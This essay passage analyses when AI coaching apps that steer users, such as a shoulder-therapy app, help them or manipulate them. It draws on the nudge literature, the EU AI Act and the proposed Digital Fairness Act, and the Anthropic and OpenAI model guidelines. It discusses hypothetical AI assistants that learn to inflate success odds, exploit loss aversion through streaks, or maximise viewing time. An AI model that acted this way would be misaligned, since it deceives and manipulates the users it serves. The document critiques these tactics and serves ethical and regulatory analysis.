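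An auditor reading the log of an assistant's actions may also find nothing to object to. For the viewer with γ = 0.3, the assistant that maximises viewing time sends no messages. To notice the problem, the auditor would have to know that a message could have helped this viewer get to bed, and that the assistant had no reason to send it.

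## Who decides that a choice is impaired, and when is correcting it manipulation?

An auditor who suspects that an app steers its users badly needs some idea of what good steering would be. That is hard to pin down even for the therapy app, whose goal hardly anyone disputes. Suppose that the user is about to skip a session and the app can send one of three messages:

- a reminder of the tennis the user wants to play again, which raises γ, the weight on the future;
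- a claim that each session has a 90% chance of strengthening the shoulder, when the true chance is 60%;
- a warning that stopping now would throw away a 12-day streak, which makes quitting feel like a loss.

Each message might get the same person to do the same exercises. Whether sending it helps or manipulates them depends on what counts as a mistake and how the message influences them.

### Better off by whose judgement?

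In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein propose that influence should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They argue that people choose worst when they get little practice, feedback is slow and the benefits come long after the effort, as is often the case with home exercises. They also argue that somebody has to arrange the options in any case. A cafeteria, for example, must put some food first.

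In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) describes a surgeon who can tell a patient either that four in five people are free of cancer for at least five years after an operation, or that one in five still has it. Both statements are true, and the surgeon has to pick one. The therapy app likewise has to describe its odds as 60% success or 40% failure. This is a good defence of choosing the hopeful description, but not of claiming a 90% chance of success.

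Thaler and Sunstein's phrase doesn't specify when people should judge. A user may welcome the streak warning at sign-up, resent it during a painful week and be grateful for it a month later. The gratitude is weak evidence if the app has meanwhile taught the user to see quitting as shameful. In *"Better off, as judged by themselves"*, Sunstein (2018) accepts part of this objection, but thinks the standard works when people have a clear preference beforehand or want help with self-control. If the nudge shapes the preference people later use to judge it, the standard may not give a single answer.

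The therapy user wants a healed shoulder, but that doesn't settle how much pain recovery is worth to them. Suppose recovery is worth 10, sessions succeed 60% of the time and each session has a burden of b. For a perfectly patient user, the expected burden of reaching the goal equals the value of recovery at 6/b steps away. This distance is 12 steps for a burden of 0.5, six for a burden of 1 and three for a burden of 2. Two physiotherapists who agree on the goal but not on the burden could therefore disagree about whether a user nine steps away is making a mistake by staying at home.

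### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) make a deeper objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. On this view, correcting a decision means working out what the inner chooser wants. They object that psychology gives no reason to believe such a chooser exists.

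For example, a user might accept ten more sessions when thinking about tennis, but only six when thinking about the pain. Neither answer has to involve a factual or logical error. Even if the app removed every false belief and lapse of attention, the user might still have no settled view of how many sessions a good serve is worth.

One reply is that an assistant doesn't need the user to have a complete set of consistent preferences. If sessions work 60% of the time, a user who thinks they work 10% of the time is wrong, whatever they want from life. And if a user asks for a reminder at seven o'clock, the app doesn't have to guess what they want. This reply works for beliefs and explicit requests, but it doesn't help an app decide how heavily the user should weigh next month against tonight.

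In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden instead proposes giving people more opportunities to get what they may want, without working out what they would want if they were rational. An app designed this way would offer the tennis reminder as a feature users could turn on. In practice, though, the people who would gain most from the reminder may never open the settings.

### What choices alone can settle

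Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare without assuming an inner chooser. Under their rule, option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, the rule doesn't rank them.

Suppose an exercise session has a burden of 4 during it and a benefit of 6 later, and the user has a β of 0.5 and no other discounting. A day ahead, burden and benefit both count half, so the session is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to the user, who plans to do it. When the time comes, only the benefit is halved, so the session is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and the user skips it. The user has chosen each option when the other was available, so neither ranks higher. If the later benefit were 10, the user would choose to exercise both times, so exercising would rank higher. If it were 3, the user would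 choose to skip both times, so skipping would rank higher.

This rule never ranks a rejected option above the one the person chose from the same set, so an assistant can't use it alone to identify a single skipped session as a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an observer to exclude choices from the analysis when other evidence shows that something went wrong in the person's attention, memory, forecasting or learning.

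The rule works well for beliefs. An observer who ignores sessions the user skipped because they believed the odds were 10% must also ignore sessions the user did because the app claimed 90%. Only choices made with roughly the right figure count, so the rule supports telling the user the truth but not exaggerating. The rule is much less clear about impatience, since a person can know every relevant fact and still prefer a quiet evening. Somebody also has to decide how much evidence of a malfunction is enough, which brings back some of the judgement the rule was meant to avoid.

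### Is a low discount factor a mistake or a value?

For the short-sighted user with γ = 0.1, skipping a session when recovery is two steps away is correct by their own weights. The user approves of the app's reminder once it has worked, but that approval can't justify the reminder, because the reminder changed the weights the user judges with.

Such a low γ may still not reflect what the user values. If a reward keeps a tenth of its weight after one day, it keeps a ten-millionth after a week. Someone who books a holiday for next month can't discount everything at that rate. A very low γ inferred from skipped sessions more likely reflects how little the user thinks about recovery at that moment. If so, reminding them would correct a lapse of attention.

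But people can also have good reasons to give the future less weight. A user caring for a dying parent may rightly put off the exercises, and an app that tracks only skipped sessions would record a low γ. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people need not be irrational to care less about their distant future if they will have little in common with their future selves. This argument might apply to saving for a pension, but it hardly applies to exercises for a shoulder that heals within weeks.

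Present bias is easier to call a mistake because present-biased people disagree with themselves over time. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge such people's welfare from a point before the first decision, when every day counts equally. The objection is that a person planning to exercise isn't in pain yet, which may help them judge more wisely or make them forget how much the exercises hurt. An app could ask the user on a rest day, and again just after a hard session, whether they want to be pushed. If they say yes both times, the case for the reminder is fairly strong.

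### Designers who see their own ideals

Somebody has to set the app's standard, and experiments suggest that people rely on their own ideals when they do. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) let some participants decide which payment options, with different dates, would be available to others. These participants often removed the impatient options, believing that this helped, even though they could have given advice instead.

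The designers did so even when all the payments were in the future, so the pull of immediate money could not be the problem. They acted more as if they wanted other people to live up to the designers' own aspirations, and they didn't mainly remove options they wished they could resist themselves.

A sporty physiotherapist who designs a therapy app might therefore give too much weight to recovery, and too little to an evening on the sofa, without noticing. One reply is that a designer's ideals can be useful evidence where most people share them, and most patients want a working shoulder. The participants were also choosing for strangers, while an app can ask its users. The finding is still a reason to let users set the trade-off, for example by saying how many sessions a week they would accept and what would make them stop.

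### What makes an influence manipulative

An assistant could apply the right standard and still use the wrong means. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The tennis reminder engages that capacity by giving the user a reason to weigh. The streak warning relies more on a reflex, the dislike of losing something. Congiu and Moscati cite a study in which a five-cent charge for disposable shopping bags almost halved demand, while a five-cent bonus for bringing a reusable bag had no significant effect. Because the sums were equal, that dislike probably explains a good part of the effect.

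The false odds are an awkward case for this account because a user who hears "90%" may think hard, calculate correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. The false odds fit this definition, since the user doesn't know that the figure is inflated. The other two messages are harder to classify. Congiu and Moscati divide transparency into knowing that an influence exists, how it works and what it is for. A notification on the screen meets the first condition, but the user may not know that the app picked the streak warning because its records show that they hate to lose.

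*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to machines. It defines a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. An app that earns +1 for every session has such an incentive, and it acts with something like intent if it picks messages because they change the user. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, which matters when the app learns from experience which messages work. But a physiotherapist who encourages a patient also has an incentive and an intent to change them, so covertness has to distinguish manipulation from ordinary help.

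A definition of manipulation could also require harm. A message that leaves the user better off would then never count as manipulation, and the dispute about welfare would return.

| What makes it manipulation | Tennis reminder | False 90% | Streak warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails to engage reflection | No, if the user can weigh it | Unclear, since the user may reason well from a false figure | Largely yes |
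| It is hidden and exploits a weakness | Only if the app hides why it chose the message | Yes | Only if the app hides why it chose the message |
| It covertly pursues an incentive to change the user | Same as above | Yes | Same as above |
| It harms the user | Not if recovery is worth the effort | Depends on the welfare standard | Depends on the welfare standard |

Parmer offers a morally neutral definition of "nudge". Some philosophers define nudges as devices that exploit people's biases, which Parmer thinks settles the moral question too early. People often decide by simple rules, or heuristics, such as doing nothing when they know too little to make an informed choice. On Parmer's definition, a nudge is a feature of the situation that makes such a rule usable. A person is nudged when the feature triggers the rule, and performs a nudged action if they then act on the rule.

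These rules are often good, and people can set them aside when they see a better way to decide. Suppose the app puts tomorrow's session in the calendar by default. Leaving it there is a sensible way to settle a minor question, and the user can still move it if their shoulder hurts. So a nudged person may be reasoning well.

Parmer worries that designers can arrange a situation so that people's own good reasoning leads them to the choice the designer wants. The false odds do something similar, although a false statistic isn't a nudge on Parmer's account. The user's planning is sound, and the app uses it to get another session.

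### Why the false odds are deception even when they help

Deceiving someone means getting them to believe something the deceiver knows is false. A person whose shoulder heals because of the deception was still deceived. Claiming that the deception led to a good outcome is also harder than it seems.

The truth can persuade the underconfident user from two steps away, but from three steps only an exaggeration can. At three steps, a session is worth −0.46 to this user at the true odds, so a user who knew the facts would decline it.

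The same holds whenever the app leaves the user's other weights alone. Exaggeration makes a difference only if the informed user would have said no, so it can count as help only by someone else's weights. An app designer who doesn't discount the future (γ = 1) might feel justified, because exercising from three steps away is then worth 5. But the designer's real objection is then to the user's impatience, and the designer has used the app to lie about the odds instead.

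A user who distrusts the app is a harder case. Suppose the true figure is 60%, but this user believes 40% when told 60%, and 60% when told 90%. Telling them 90% gives them an accurate belief, but the statement is still false. Once they find out, the exaggeration stops working, and they may also ignore an honest warning to rest an inflamed shoulder. The app could instead show them how many of their own sessions have raised their strength, which they can check. It would have to include the bad weeks, because a selective chart can mislead even if its data are true.

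The streak warning raises a different problem. The app itself made losing a streak a real loss, and people who quit anyway may feel worse than if they had never had a streak. Suppose 100 perfectly patient users are four steps from the goal and would quit without the warning, which is worth 0 to them. The warning persuades 60 of them to finish, which is worth 3.33 each on average. The other 40 still quit and feel a loss of 6 each. The total gain is 200 and the total loss is 240, so the warning leaves the group worse off by 40, even though most of them finished and the app recorded a success.

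### Consent, disclosure and the off switch

A user could tick a box at sign-up that says "motivate me by whatever works". This might reasonably cover the reminder and the streak. It is much weaker as permission to lie about the chance of success, because a patient needs to know that chance to agree to the exercises at all. People in a drug trial agree that they may get a placebo, but the researchers tell them so. An equally open app would have to tell users that its figures may be inflated, and users would then stop believing the figures.

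Telling people about a nudge doesn't always weaken it. In *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) told people recording their wishes for end-of-life care that the form had a default and what it was for. The default still influenced them. *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (Bruns and colleagues, 2018) found much the same for contributions to climate protection. Other nudges are more fragile. Congiu and Moscati cite evidence that a decoy, such as the print-only magazine offer, stops working when people have the time and incentive to revise their choice.

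The tennis reminder should still work if people are told how it is meant to influence them, because it states their reason for exercising. Nobody knows whether the streak warning would. A micro-randomised trial could test this by adding a line such as "we're showing you this because people dislike losing a streak" to a random half of the warnings.

A right to switch the messages off protects users whose goals have changed, but a present-biased user may use it just when the messages are most useful. In the earlier example, an exercise session has a burden of 4 and a later benefit of 6. The user values the session at −1 if it is today and +1 if it is tomorrow. They would therefore switch off today's message, which might have got them to exercise, but leave tomorrow's on.

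If turning off the messages took effect the next day, this user would keep them on. A user for whom the benefit is only 3 would turn them off, because even tomorrow's session seems worth −0.5 to them. The delay therefore separates a passing temptation from a change of mind. Users should choose the delay for themselves, and it should apply only to messages, because a user whose shoulder hurts must be free to skip a session at once.

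### What the EU's AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some forms of AI manipulation since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, published that month, set out four conditions for Article 5(1)(a), all of which must hold:

1. Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
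3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide as they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, partly because violating it can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

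The original proposal was narrower still, covering only subliminal techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the final text also covers distortion that nobody intended. The Commission cites Carroll, Chan and colleagues to explain that a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, and adds that it can also learn them through training on human feedback. A therapy app that learned by itself to overstate the odds could therefore meet the second condition.

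The message would probably not meet the fourth condition, significant harm, because the Commission doesn't count bruises or temporary discomfort. A user who does ten tiring sessions because of a false statistic has been deceived, but Article 5 most likely doesn't prohibit the deception. If the same message kept someone exercising with an inflamed shoulder until a tendon tore, Article 5 might prohibit it.

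The Commission gives a similar example of a well-being chatbot that is supposed to keep people healthy. If the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities to get them to exercise excessively without rest or water, and a heart attack is foreseeable, the ban applies even though the provider meant well. What the provider did to prevent the harm also matters. The ban is much less likely to apply to a therapy app that stops urging users on as soon as they report sharp pain than to one that only counts sessions.

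The ban does not cover "lawful persuasion". According to the law firm Wiggin, whether an AI system persuades or manipulates depends partly on how transparent it is and whether its design undermines people's autonomy. The Commission encourages providers to explain what their systems do and to give users control over them. It also regards knowing how a system might affect one's behaviour as part of making an informed decision, which is a reason to tell users why they get a particular message.

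According to the European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, that follows the applicable law and medical standards, such as explicit consent. An app that a clinic prescribes, with the patient's consent to reminders, should therefore fall outside the bans, but one that someone downloads to get fitter may not count as medical treatment. Inflated odds would be hard to reconcile with medical standards in either case.

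Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. This ban doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. Present bias isn't on the list, and the Commission explicitly excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it. A disability means a long-term impairment, so the effects of a stroke might count, but an injury that heals in weeks probably wouldn't. The impairments that these assistants estimate are therefore not in themselves protected vulnerabilities under the Act.

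Authorities normally assess a system's effect on the average member of the group it targets, but if the manipulation is tailored to individuals, they may examine its effect on a specific person. For example, if an app identifies which users can't bear to lose a streak, the company couldn't defend it by showing that the average user ignores a warning that their streak is about to end.

### The Digital Fairness Act, so far a proposal

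Consumer law has a lower threshold than the AI Act. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice can be unlawful without causing significant harm if it is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have made. The Commission points to a ruling that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision, so the rule could apply to the chart that leaves out the bad weeks.

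On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace this directive with the Digital Fairness Act. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it before it becomes law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The package would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

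Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", whatever the trader's business model. The text also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A company that kept people on its therapy app by claiming a 90% success rate would then face legal trouble even if the exercises helped them.

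Article 17 of the proposal would cover the streak. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the recent KIDS Act proposal are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Traders would have to let users disable features that Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, describes as "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use". The named examples include streaks, autoplay and certain AI interactions. A therapy app might argue that doing shoulder exercises for twelve days in a row isn't compulsive, but it would be simpler to let users turn the streak off.

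The Commission considered having such features off by default but decided against it, partly because this would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, finds this hard to accept and expects a repeat of cookie banners, with users left to protect themselves through awkward menus. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in.

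If the therapy app made streaks opt-in, every user with a streak would have asked for one. But this would leave out users who never look at the settings, a weakness it shares with Sugden's approach. The delayed off switch might also run into difficulties, because the proposal would ban deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and a regulator might not distinguish a delay that users chose from one that a company imposed.

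The proposal would also widen the idea of vulnerability to include any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a person's judgement. Age and disability would no longer be the main test. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal emphasises that these circumstances can be as ordinary as exhaustion or loneliness. A painful evening after a bad day at work affects whether someone exercises, but it would hardly be grave enough to count.

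A company could also exploit the app's estimates of which users neglect the future, since those users are likely to accept a cheap first month and forget to cancel. The proposal would stop free trials from turning into paid plans unless the user actively accepts. It would also ban advertising based on profiles that use sensitive data, which in EU law includes health data. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposal's article on advertising leaves out a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which was part of the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment.

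### The laboratories' own rules

Companies that build coaches on language models also depend on how the developers want those models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It treats influence as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it or if the person would be upset to find out about it.

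By these rules, Claude could remind the user of tennis, because the appeal is accurate and relevant. It could not give the 90% figure, since the constitution rules out even white lies. It could warn that a neglected shoulder may stiffen, if that is true, but warning that the user will lose a streak comes close to exploiting a bias. A business that builds on Claude can restrict what Claude does, but may not have it manipulate users against their interests, for instance through false urgency. Under the constitution, a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, which is close to Thaler and Sunstein's standard.

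In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it. If a user who once asked for daily encouragement now writes "leave me alone tonight", a model following this guidance would normally stop, but it could ask the next day whether the user still has the original goal.

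Both documents describe what the companies want, but the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues suggests that training doesn't guarantee it. The rules also apply only to what the models do, so a clinic can write the 90% message itself and have a simple scheduling program send it every morning.
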